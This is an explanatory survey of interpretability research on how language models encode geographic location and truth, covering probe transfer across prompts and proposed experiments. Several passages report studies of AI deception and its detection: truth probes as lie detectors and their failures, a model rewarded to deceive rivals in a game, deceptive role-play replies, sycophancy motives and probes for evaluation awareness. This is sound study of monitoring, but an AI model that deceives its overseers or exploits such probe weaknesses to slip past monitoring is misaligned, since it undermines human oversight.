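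For each coded city, they used 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away so that a nearby city couldn't reveal the answer. They wrote each question in five ways. Including some comparisons between the coded cities, this came to 25,225 examples. They also randomly raised or lowered each distance by up to 200 km so that the model couldn't match it exactly to a memorised distance.

One distance puts the unknown city on a circle around the known one. A second circle usually leaves two possible points, and a third picks one of them. The random error has a standard deviation of $200/\sqrt{3}$, or about 115 km, but it averages out over many distances. If the known cities lie in all directions, the best estimate from $n$ of them has an error in each coordinate of about

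$$115 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \text{ km}$$

which is about 7 km for 500 cities. The training data therefore determined the location quite precisely, but only when taken together.

Treutlein and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models questions unlike those in training. GPT-3.5 correctly named a coded city 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned models, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five cities. When asked to choose a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, it put 57% of its probability on the right answer. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

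The models did this without reasoning step by step at test time. Putting up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, instead of fine-tuning on them, gave results no better than the baselines. The models had evidently combined the examples during training. They had some help from an instruction, used in both training and testing, that the codes stood for real cities.

GPT-3.5's typical error was 283 km when it estimated distances to known cities at least 2,000 km away. It did worse on closer cities, and on the distance between a coded city and its real counterpart, which should be zero. A model could name City 50337 as Paris and still misjudge its distance from Paris. Treutlein and colleagues think the model had trouble producing distances shorter than those in its training examples.

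GPT-3.5 also had trouble identifying less famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues therefore chose five famous cities.

These results show that a model can learn a location without seeing its coordinates and then use it under very different prompts. They are weaker evidence that the model has an internal map, because it may have linked the code to the famous city that best fitted the distances, then answered from its associations with that city. To generate the distances, it needed some knowledge of where Paris and Santiago are, but this could come from a map, from memorised coordinates or from many memorised distances. The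 researchers fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's interface, so they couldn't look at the activations.

### Whether a new place joins the old map

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) repeated the city task on Gemma 3 12B, whose activations are accessible. Fine-tuning all the layers produced almost no success on the new questions. Fine-tuning a single layer, or training one vector and adding it to the activations at the code name, worked to some extent when the hidden city was Tokyo, but only around layers 14 to 16. The vector result suggests that a single change at the name can affect answers to several kinds of question.

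Wang and colleagues report that this vector usually pointed in a very different direction from the one that would turn the activation for the code into the activation for the real city, and that repeated training runs produced different vectors. The similarity scores they plot come from a parallel task with mathematical functions. A location probe trained on ordinary city names, which they didn't try, might therefore fail to locate a coded city even if the model answered questions about it correctly.

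Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small models from scratch on seven geometric tasks, such as calculating distances, angles and compass directions, for 5,075 real cities identified by code names. The models were never given any coordinates, but a linear probe could still recover the cities' positions from the activations, so a probe can find coordinates that a model has not memorised.

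Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and introduced them by fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned only on angles could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but a model fine-tuned only on distances could use them only for distances.

The activations showed a similar pattern. Park trained a probe on 4,000 of the original cities and applied it to Atlantis. The probe worked fairly well on a model that had learned Atlantis from angles and compass directions, but failed on one that had learned it from distances and perimeters. Across all pairs of tasks, errors were nearly ten times as large when one of the two was distance. A model that had Atlantis in its original training data placed it as accurately as any other city, so the mid-ocean position didn't cause the errors.

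Chance in the original training can matter too. Yang and Park trained 278 models of this kind that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. Their losses after this training were similar, but their later accuracy on angles that mixed the two groups of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Median accuracy on angles within one group was 0.89, but many models that did well on these failed on the mixed examples, so accuracy within a group was a poor guide to how well a model could relate places across the whole map.

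These models had only a few layers and learned only geometry, so large language models may behave differently. GPT-3.5 did apply what it learned from distances to questions about food, but its examples also included compass directions. It also already represented Paris, so it only had to connect a code to an existing city, whereas Atlantis had no existing counterpart. A coded location in the middle of the Atlantic would test this explanation on a large model, because the model would have no famous city to connect it to.

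## Truth probes under changed prompts

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a location probe trained on place names alone still works when the prompt asks for coordinates. Researchers have run similar tests on probes for whether a statement is true, because they hope to use these probes as lie detectors, which would have to work under prompts that nobody anticipated.

### How a truth probe works, and three ways it can fail

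To build a truth probe, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", runs them through a model and usually saves the activation at the last token. The researcher then trains a classifier on these activations to separate the true statements from the false ones. A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot h$ from the activation $h$ and labels the statement true if the score is above a threshold. The weights $w$ are called a truth direction.

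Accuracy depends on the threshold, but AUROC, another common measure, doesn't. AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 1 is a perfect ordering, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ordering.

Suppose true statements score 1, false ones score −1 and the threshold is 0. If a new prompt adds 3 to every score, true statements score 4 and false ones score 2. The probe now calls everything true, so its accuracy on a balanced set is 50%, but its AUROC is still 1. This is a shift in the average activation, and resetting the threshold fixes it. A new prompt could also make the model encode truth along another direction, or stop it encoding truth at all. Training a new probe under the new prompt separates these two cases:

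| Effect of the new prompt | Old probe's accuracy | Old probe's AUROC | New probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the average activation | low | high | high |
| Changes the direction | low | low | high |
| Removes the information | low | low | low |

An AUROC far below 0.5 means the probe reliably ranks false statements above true ones, so it still detects information related to truth.

### Negated statements

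Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that truth probes worked on topics left out of their training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes, which were small neural networks, for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. At the last layer, the probes were 82.6% accurate on scientific facts. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 40.8% at that layer and 37.3% at the two other layers they tried. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

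Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that merely correlates with truth in simple statements. A shifted threshold can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the negated statements were true. If true statements still tended to score higher, no threshold would bring accuracy much below 50%.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They modelled the activation for a statement as

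$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for statements of that kind, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ always points from false to true, but $t_P$ reverses when the statement contains a negation.

Going from false to true therefore changes the activation by $2(t_G + t_P)$ in affirmative statements and by $2(t_G - t_P)$ in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements would tend to use the direction $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, the gap between its scores for true and false is then

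$$2(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right)$$

which is negative if $t_P$ is the longer of the two. In that case the probe gets negated statements backwards.

When Bürger and colleagues trained on both affirmative and negated statements in LLaMA3-8B, the general direction separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98. The two kinds still needed slightly different thresholds, so their detector also estimates whether a statement is negated. They tested it on 104 clear-cut replies that the model gave in role-play, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. It was 94% accurate, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

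How well a probe handles negation also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. As the formula would predict, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near zero on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. The two directions explained about the same amount at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used in a similar model. In later layers, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, and the probes handled negation well. This pattern doesn't account for Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which came from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, but they used an older model and non-linear probes.

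Other evidence supports a truth direction that is at least fairly general. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements comparing two numbers and tested them on Spanish translations, with 97% accuracy in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. Garg calculates that a classifier with access only to the wording would get 49% on the same test. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports mixed results. A Llama-3.3-70B probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. The model therefore contained the information, but the probe trained on narrow data had learned the wrong direction.

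Lie detection still looks difficult. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona.

### Banana and shed

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without using labels. The method gives the model each question twice, once with each possible answer filled in, and looks for a direction that assigns the two versions probabilities that add up to 1 and are not both close to 0.5. The hope was that few other features would behave like this.

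Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can meet both conditions perfectly by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions. If the feature $h$ is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, the probe can assign probability $h$ to one answer and $1 - h$ to the other.

They then showed it happening in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The original prompt contained a film review and ended with "the sentiment of this example is positive" or "the sentiment of this example is negative". The modified prompt added one word at the end, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the others. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods classified the reviews' sentiment well under the original prompt. Under the modified prompt, their accuracy fell to chance (50%), and many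 runs of contrast-consistent search separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews with 100% accuracy.

The model still represented the sentiment of the reviews, but the extra word had become the most prominent feature. Plots of the activations showed both, and logistic regression trained with labels could still classify the sentiment, although Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy only on the training data.

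Location probes are less exposed to this problem because they are trained on true coordinates, which discourages them from relying on an irrelevant word such as "banana". The ten random tokens that lowered Llama-2's location scores would have been much harder for a probe to ignore than a single word chosen from two options.

### From a bare statement to a question

The 2026 study by Poulis and colleagues also includes a close parallel to the missing experiment on places. They trained probes on bare statements about cities and tested them on the same statements inside a prompt that began "Is the following correct?" and ended "Answer:". They also compared the directions of probes trained separately under each prompt, including several control prompts:

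| Text before the statement | Text after it | Truth direction compared with the bare statement's |
|---|---|---|
| Is the following correct? | nothing | very similar |
| Is the following correct? | Answer. | very different |
| Is the following correct? | Answer: | very different |
| Read the following sentence. | Answer: | different, but less so |
| Green table running bright. | Answer: | different, but less so |

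They always took the activation at the last token, which is the statement's full stop in the first row and a token after "Answer" in the other rows.

In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, the truth direction changed a lot only when the prompt continued to the point where the model had to answer. The question alone changed it very little when the readout stayed on the statement, although they present the change mainly as an effect of instructing the model to judge correctness. The evidence on location fits this pattern well. A coordinate question barely affected the scores for Llama-2, where the readout was at the place name, and helped much more with the photographs given to Qwen, where the readout was presumably at the end of the prompt.

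For simple city statements, the directions under the two main prompts were almost at right angles, yet the old probe's AUROC dropped sharply only in certain layers. Two probes at right angles can both work. For example, if true statements have higher values than false ones in both of an activation's first two numbers, one probe can use only the first number and the other only the second. The angle between two probes is therefore weaker evidence of a change in the model than a failed transfer.

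Where the AUROC did drop, the direction encoding truth must have changed, because a shifted threshold doesn't affect AUROC and new probes could still find the information under the question. The effect was larger for statements that required counting, such as those about how many of five listed cities are in Germany.

### When retraining creates the difference

Training a new probe for each prompt can hide a change in how the model encodes a property, as it may have done for Llama-2. It can also make a stable model look unstable. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

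Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instructions, with 1,000 trials each. He trained probes to read the secret value from the last token of the prompt, using only trials with an ally, and tested them on trials with a rival. When he trained a separate probe for each of 14 versions, AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of the truth. When he trained one probe on the remaining version and applied it to the other 14, AUROC ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For the version with the largest gap, both probes were 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the version's own probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the shared probe 0.986.

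This happens because, with an ally, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe trained on those trials could have learned to predict either one, and the training data can't show which. With a rival, the two are opposites, so a probe that predicts the answer the model should give will get the true value wrong.

In another experiment, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for deceiving rivals until it did so on every trial. A probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, which might suggest that the model had learned to suppress the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. It had about twice as many examples, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair, but it does show that the information was still there. (The prompt states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a copy of it.)

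A reused probe can do much worse than a new one. When Jayabahu took probes trained on prompts that stated the value and applied them to prompts where the model had to work it out, AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. He recommends reporting both scores. He also cites Natarajan and colleagues, who trained about 2,000 deception probes with different pairs of prompts and tested them on the same data. The choice of training prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC.

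### Tests that look like tests

Some researchers use probes to check whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Devbunova (2026) suspected in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that such probes were detecting the layout of test questions. The probes are usually trained to separate benchmark questions, often multiple choice, from ordinary chat requests. Devbunova added chat requests rewritten in benchmark format and, as a casual-looking test, opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark. The table gives the percentage of prompts that probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

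| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Chat requests | Chat requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe relied on format. Rewriting the chat requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't responding to formal language in general.

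Devbunova takes the second row as evidence that a probe can learn the real distinction once it can no longer rely on format. This is less certain, because the second probe was trained on examples from all four sources and may have learned to recognise the style of each. Success on a source left out of training would be more convincing.

### What carries over to places

The problem in the game with allies and rivals also arises in geography. Just before a model completes "The coordinates of Lyon are", the city's latitude is the same as the number the model should write next. This is true of every place, so training a probe on more places wouldn't separate the two. The training data would have to include prompts that call for a different answer.

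A shift in the average activation is also a bigger problem for location probes than for truth probes, because it affects R² but not AUROC. Correlation isn't affected by a constant offset either, so it can help show whether a drop in R² comes from such an offset or from something more serious.

In other respects, location should be more stable than truth. A probe can't read a statement's truth until the statement is complete, because a fragment such as "The city of Paris is in" is neither true nor false, and adding "not" reverses the statement's truth value. The model can represent Lyon's location as soon as it has processed the name, and an instruction to lie or play a character doesn't change where Lyon is. The surrounding text matters mainly when a name is ambiguous, as "Paris" would be in a conversation about Texas.

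Location is also easier than truth to predict from the words alone. In most of the truth datasets that Garg examined, a statement's wording barely helps predict whether it is true. But the spelling of the names, or the static word vectors that Barenholtz tested, are enough to achieve much of a location probe's score. A location probe could therefore keep much of its score under a new prompt even if the prompt changed everything the model adds to the words in the name.

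## How to tell a stored location from a recalled coordinate

The experiment missing from the literature is small enough for one person to run. It needs an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, and the place names, coordinates and code that Gurnee and Tegmark have put online. An activation of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, so storing two activations for each of 40,000 places under each of five prompts takes about 3.3 gigabytes per layer.

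### Five prompts and two readouts

| Prompt | Text up to the name | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bare name | Lyon | nothing |
| Coordinate question | What are the latitude and longitude of Lyon | coordinates |
| Comparison | Which is further north, Madrid or Lyon | location, but no figures |
| Unrelated question | In which year did people found Lyon | a date |
| Neutral text | The meeting ended early on Monday. Lyon | nothing |

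All the wording comes before the name, where the causal mask allows it to affect the name's activation. Every prompt then ends with "? Answer:", which can't affect that activation because it comes after the name. A single run therefore gives both readouts, one at the last token of the name and one at the colon, just before the answer.

The neutral sentence, which shows whether any preceding text changes the signal, should have as many tokens as the coordinate question. Using the same sentence for every place avoids the noise that separate random tokens may have added in the Llama-2 experiment. Madrid has to stay the same in every comparison for the same reason.

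It is hard to choose a property unrelated to location. Food is a poor choice because a question about a town's typical dish probably also leads the model to represent the town's region. Founding dates are better, but they still correlate with location, since cities in the Americas tend to be younger than those in Europe. The number of letters in the name would be a better choice still.

The name should have a space before it in every prompt, including the bare one, so that it is always tokenized the same way. Writing each question in several ways also helps, because even two wordings of the coordinate question won't give identical activations. The loss between those two wordings shows how much of the loss between different questions is ordinary variation.

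### The transfer matrix

The experimenter trains one probe under each of the five prompts and tests it under all five, always on held-out places. This gives a transfer matrix for each readout position, a five-by-five table of R² values with the training prompts in the rows and the test prompts in the columns. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) fills in one row of a transfer matrix for trivia questions, by training probes on a default prompt and applying them unchanged to a shorter prompt and a wordier one.

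A probe for latitude trained under prompt $i$ predicts

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + (a - m_i)\cdot w_i$$

where $a$ is a place's activation, $m_i$ is the average activation under that prompt, $w_i$ holds the weights and $\bar{y}$ is the average latitude. If the same probe receives activations from prompt $j$, the experimenter can leave $m_i$ in place (raw transfer) or replace it with $m_j$, the new prompt's own average (centred transfer). The two sets of predictions differ by the same amount for every place:

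$$b_{ij} = (m_j - m_i)\cdot w_i$$

If the centred predictions are right on average, this offset lowers the score by its square divided by $V$, the variance of the true latitudes:

$$R^2_{\text{raw}} = R^2_{\text{centred}} - \frac{b_{ij}^2}{V}$$

In this invented example with three of the prompts, the latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, so $V$ is 625. All three probes read latitude along nearly the same direction. Along that direction, the coordinate question moves every place 30 degrees north of its position under the bare name, and the founding question moves every place 20 degrees south. Each cell gives the raw R² and then the centred one.

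| Trained on | Tested on bare name | Tested on coordinate question | Tested on founding question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare name | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.58 → 0.86 | 0.20 → 0.84 |
| Coordinate question | −0.59 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.90 | −3.18 → 0.82 |
| Founding question | 0.21 → 0.85 | −3.16 → 0.84 | 0.87 → 0.87 |

For the bare-name probe on the coordinate question, every place moves by the same amount and the arrangement of places is almost unchanged. This offset lowers the score by 30²/625, or 1.44, from 0.86 to −0.58. Someone who saw only the raw score could wrongly conclude that the coordinate question had destroyed the representation.

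A study that trains a new probe for each prompt reports only the diagonal, where the scores are 0.88, 0.90 and 0.87 with or without centring. These scores would not reveal even a complete change of direction, like the rotation worked out for Llama-2. After such a change, the bare-name probe would score zero or less on the coordinate question, even with centring. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves, for a simplified two-class case, that a probe trained to tell squares from circles among red shapes works on blue ones exactly to the extent that the two colours share a shape direction.

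A prompt can also change the strength of the signal. If a question halved the signal, a probe that was perfect on bare names would put each place half as far from the average as it should. The centred R² would be 0.75, but the correlation would still be 1, so both are worth reporting.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found a transfer failure of this kind in *Gotta Catch them all*, a study of why Gemma-2-9B agrees with users who are wrong. They trained a probe to distinguish three motives (warmth, flattery and avoiding conflict) on prompts that gave the model a persona, then applied it to scenarios without one. At layer 22 it was 45% accurate, when guessing would give 33%. Accuracy rose to 82% when they standardised the activations separately for each kind of prompt, which subtracts each dimension's average and gives every dimension the same spread. A new probe reached 100%, so an offset could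 not explain the whole failure. Centring also helped in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), where subtracting each language's average activation made it much easier to match sentences with their translations.

The matrix need not be symmetric. Suppose a model has a rough map whenever it processes a place name and adds memorised digits only when the prompt asks for coordinates. A probe trained on bare names would transfer well to the coordinate question, because the map is present under both prompts. A probe trained on the coordinate question would rely on the more precise digits, so it would do badly on bare names, where they are missing. A gap in this direction would be good evidence that the model recalls coordinates when asked for them, as long as it was much larger than the gap between two wordings of the same question.

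### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) call their random-label check a control task. They gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%.

The probes could learn random labels because most words in the test text had also appeared in training. Hewitt and Liang point out that, apart from lucky guesses, a probe's accuracy on random labels can't exceed the share of test words that appeared in training. No test place should appear in training, so if every place gets random coordinates, R² on the test places should be zero or slightly below. Anything higher means information has leaked from the training set.

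A transfer matrix makes it easy to leak places from the training set into the test set. If Lyon is in the training set under its bare name and in the test set under the coordinate question, a probe can succeed just by identifying Lyon. All versions of a place therefore have to go on the same side of the split. Gurnee and Tegmark took a similar precaution with their New York data, keeping buildings from the same complex together.

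Random labels for whole groups are more informative here. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two group-based controls for probes that predict which steps in a model's reasoning will work when copied into another run. One gives all the steps at the same position a single random label. The other shuffles the true labels among steps at the same position. Geographic probes can use the same controls with places grouped by country.

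In the first version, the experimenter picks a random point on the globe for each country and assigns it to every place there. A probe can learn these labels only by reading which country a place is in. If it scores about as well as with real coordinates, the original score didn't require a map. (The model might still have one, since activations can contain both.)

In the second, places in the same country swap their real coordinates, so each place keeps its country but loses its correct position within it. R² would barely change, because it depends mostly on the country. The within-country correlation that Barenholtz used is a better score, because it should fall to about zero after the swap. Places in the same country aren't independent, so the error bars should come from resampling whole countries, as Barenholtz did.

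*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks, reporting that a method that other tests showed to be selective still scored 74% on parts of speech assigned to words at random. This is probably because a representation that identifies a word also indirectly carries any label tied to that word. When the probe is tested on places it wasn't trained on, this objection applies only to the country version.

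### Word vectors and missing countries

Static word vectors provide a single baseline for the whole matrix, and a score above it shows that the model has added something to the associations of the words in a name. The experimenter can also subtract from the activations whatever the vectors predict, as Barenholtz did, and recompute the matrix from what remains. If transfer was good before the subtraction and poor after it, the signal that survived rewording was mostly word association.

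A group holdout stops the probe from learning a country's position from other places there. Combining it with the matrix means training the probe on bare names without any Egyptian places, then testing it on Egyptian places under the coordinate question. A probe on country labels alone provides a comparison. The holdout doesn't rule out coordinate recall, because if the digit 3 in "30° N" has its own direction in the activations, the probe can learn that direction from Texas and apply it to Cairo.

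### Places whose coordinates the model cannot state

Recall can't explain an accurate position for a place whose coordinates the model never memorised. To find such places, the experimenter asks for every place's coordinates in several wordings, with worked examples to show a base model the answer format. The experimenter then keeps the places for which the model names the right country but gives coordinates hundreds of kilometres off, or none at all. Without the country check, many of the places kept would be ones the model doesn't recognise.

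The probe should be trained only on places whose coordinates the model states correctly, then tested on places whose coordinates it doesn't. If the probe puts obscure towns in the right part of their country, coordinate recall isn't the source, unless the model has memorised coordinates that it never outputs. Failure would be much weaker evidence, because a model trained on little text about a village may also lack a good representation of its location.

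Places that the model gets wrong also let us compare the probe's reading with the model's own answer. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, trained their regressions on the models' answers, whether or not these were correct. If the model gives 48° N for a town at 44° N, a probe at the colon should read about 48, because the model is about to output that number. If the reading at the town's name is near 44, the location at the name and the written answer have different sources. If it is also near 48, they probably share a source, which could be either an incorrect stored location or an incorrect memorised coordinate.

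### Digit boundaries

Frankfurt is at 50.1° N and Darmstadt, 27 km to the south, is at 49.9° N, so their latitudes start with different digits. If a model had retrieved only the tens digit, a probe would put Frankfurt at 55° N, level with Denmark, and Darmstadt at 45° N, level with Turin.

To look for such jumps, the experimenter plots predicted latitude against true latitude for the held-out places. The points should follow a fairly smooth line if the model has stored a map, but form a staircase with steps at 40, 50 and 60 degrees if it retrieves the first digit of the latitude. Borders could also cause some of these steps, since the border between Kansas and Nebraska follows the 40th parallel and several Canadian provinces end at the 60th. A fair check would compare the steps at multiples of ten with those at other latitudes, such as 43 and 57 degrees, and would do so within single countries.

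The staircase disappears if the model has retrieved every digit, because a linear probe can add them up into a smooth estimate. The model's errors may still show that it recalled digits. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B sums of several numbers and found that about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. For a sum of 833, the model was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. A model that gets single digits of a latitude wrong would tend to be off by exactly 10 degrees or exactly 1, whereas errors from an imprecise stored location should become steadily rarer as they get larger.

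Levy and Geva also trained probes to read single digits. Each probe predicts a point on a circle, $(\cos(2\pi t/10), \sin(2\pi t/10))$, where $t$ is the digit. For numbers of up to four digits, these probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B. Predicting the whole number directly worked less than 1% of the time.

The same kind of probe could look for the units digit of a latitude, such as the 5 in Lyon's 45.76. A map whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 degrees would get that digit right only about 13% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If a probe read the digit correctly at the place name for half of the held-out places, with no question in the prompt, memorised digits would be by far the best explanation. This may be the sharpest test of recall in the set. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the model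 might store digits in a form that the circular probe can't read. The probe should therefore first be shown to work at the colon after the coordinate question, for places whose latitude the model states correctly.

### A globe instead of a grid

To avoid the jump in longitude at the 180th meridian, the probes that jacob_drori trained for *there is a globe in your llm* predicted positions in three dimensions:

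$$x = \cos\phi\cos\lambda, \qquad y = \cos\phi\sin\lambda, \qquad z = \sin\phi$$

where $\phi$ is latitude, $\lambda$ is longitude and the Earth has a radius of 1. Fiji is then at about (−0.95, 0.03, −0.31) and Samoa at (−0.96, −0.14, −0.24), which are close together, as they should be. On a held-out fifth of the places, read 70% of the way through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average error was 535 miles (861 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth.

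This target is also harder to predict from memorised digits. Lyon's position is (0.70, 0.06, 0.72), numbers that hardly any text would contain. A probe could still read $z$ from the digits of the latitude, but $x$ and $y$ each multiply a function of latitude by a function of longitude, and a linear probe can't multiply. A probe that relies on recalled digits should therefore do worse on $x$ and $y$ than on plain coordinates, while one that reads a globe-like representation should do at least as well. Country labels can produce either target, so this comparison can't show whether a probe relies on them.

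Text embeddings, the vectors that commercial models return for search and sorting, show some sign of a loop in longitude. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* tried to order cities along three stretches of longitude. The stretch from Tokyo to Manhattan, which crosses the 180th meridian, gave the best order, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.85, against 0.79 and 0.45 for the other two. But each input included the country's name, which would account for much of the order.

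### Moving a place along the probe's direction

All of these readings could come from information that the model never uses. So the last step is to change the activation at "Lyon" so that the probe gives a location further south, then see whether the model's answers change.

Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 models for the latitude, longitude, population, birth year and other numeric properties of well-known places and people. They then shifted the models' activations along the direction they had found for each property by regression. The stated values generally moved with the shift, though longitude moved less steadily than most. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation between the size of the shift and the stated value was 0.85.

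The pushes also changed answers about other properties, with an average correlation of 0.58. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. Some of this is reasonable, since a person born later should also die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may partly use the same directions to represent the size of any number, whatever it measures. Pushing Lyon "north" could then raise the stated latitude just by making the model write a bigger number.

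Questions without figures, such as "Which is further north, Toulouse or Lyon?", avoid this problem. Toulouse is at 43.6° N, Lyon at 45.8° and Lille at 50.6°. If the model compares latitudes, pushing Lyon 4 degrees south, to 41.8°, should change its answer, but pushing Lille equally far should not, because Lille would still be north of Toulouse. Over many towns and several sizes of push, answers should change mainly when the push is larger than the difference in latitude between the town and Toulouse. Country labels don't predict this pattern, because all of these towns are in France. The push should not change answers about population or founding dates.

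The probe's own weights may be a poor choice of direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains that regression can miss the direction along which a model represents a property if another feature also varies in the data, and suggests using the difference between two averages instead. For latitude, the experimenter could subtract the average activation of the southern half of each country's places from that of the northern half, then average the result over countries. This direction, $d$, contains little information about which country a place is in. To move the probe's reading by $\Delta$ degrees, the experimenter adds $t\,d$ to the activation, with

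$$t = \frac{\Delta}{w \cdot d}$$

and compares the result with a random push of the same length. The reading should stay within the range of real places, or the model may fail simply because its activations are abnormal.

If pushing the activations had no effect, that would prove little by itself. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), probes could identify a task perfectly from the examples in a prompt, yet replacing the activations at any one token never switched the model to another task at any of 28 layers. Replacing them at several tokens together worked up to 96% of the time. A sensible starting point is to follow Heinzerling and Inui, who pushed the activations at up to four tokens and in five neighbouring layers.

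The experimenter can also copy activations at the colon from one question to another. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) uses two controls. The first copies a prompt's activations back into the same prompt, which should change nothing. The second copies from a question that has the same answer for a different reason. For example, Lyon is both further north and older than Madrid, so "Which is older, Madrid or Lyon?" could be the control for "Which is further north, Madrid or Lyon?" If copying from the age question has as much effect as copying from the latitude question, the experiment has transferred the word "Lyon" and not the city's location.

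### What each explanation predicts

The table separates recall on request from recall at every mention of a name, because the two predict different results for bare names. The readout is taken at the name unless a row lists another position.

| Test | Map-like location | Recall only when asked | Recall at every mention | Country and associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on bare names | good | poor | good if the model knows the figures | good between countries, weaker within them |
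| Bare-name probe on the coordinate question, centred | good | poor | good | good |
| Country known, coordinates not stated | right part of the country | no location | no location | right country, perhaps the right region |
| Last whole digit of latitude | no better than the map's precision allows | readable only after a coordinate question | readable under every prompt | close to guessing |
| Three-dimensional target | as good as latitude and longitude | worse | worse | about as good |
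| Push south, then ask which town is further north | answer depends on distance | no change | possible change | change only if associations shift |

The second and third rows together would distinguish a map from both kinds of recall, but not from associations. The best evidence for that distinction is the order of towns within a country and the effect of a push there. Even good results on both would leave some doubt, because a model could order towns from north to south using enough associations like Lille with Belgium and Toulouse with Spain. If word statistics produce maps as Karkada and colleagues describe, a sufficiently detailed set of associations may be the same thing as a map.

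A model quite likely has memorised coordinates for famous cities such as Paris but only a vague position for a village. Average scores would then fall between the columns. Grouping places by how accurately the model outputs their coordinates would help separate the two cases, but a place's fame affects everything the model learns about it, including its map position.

The comparison question is also ambiguous, because a model could answer it by recalling both latitudes without writing them out. If location were readable at the colon after the comparison and coordinate questions but not after the founding question, the model might be using stored locations or recalling coordinates, in either case only when the question calls for it. The digit probe could distinguish these explanations only if it found digits.

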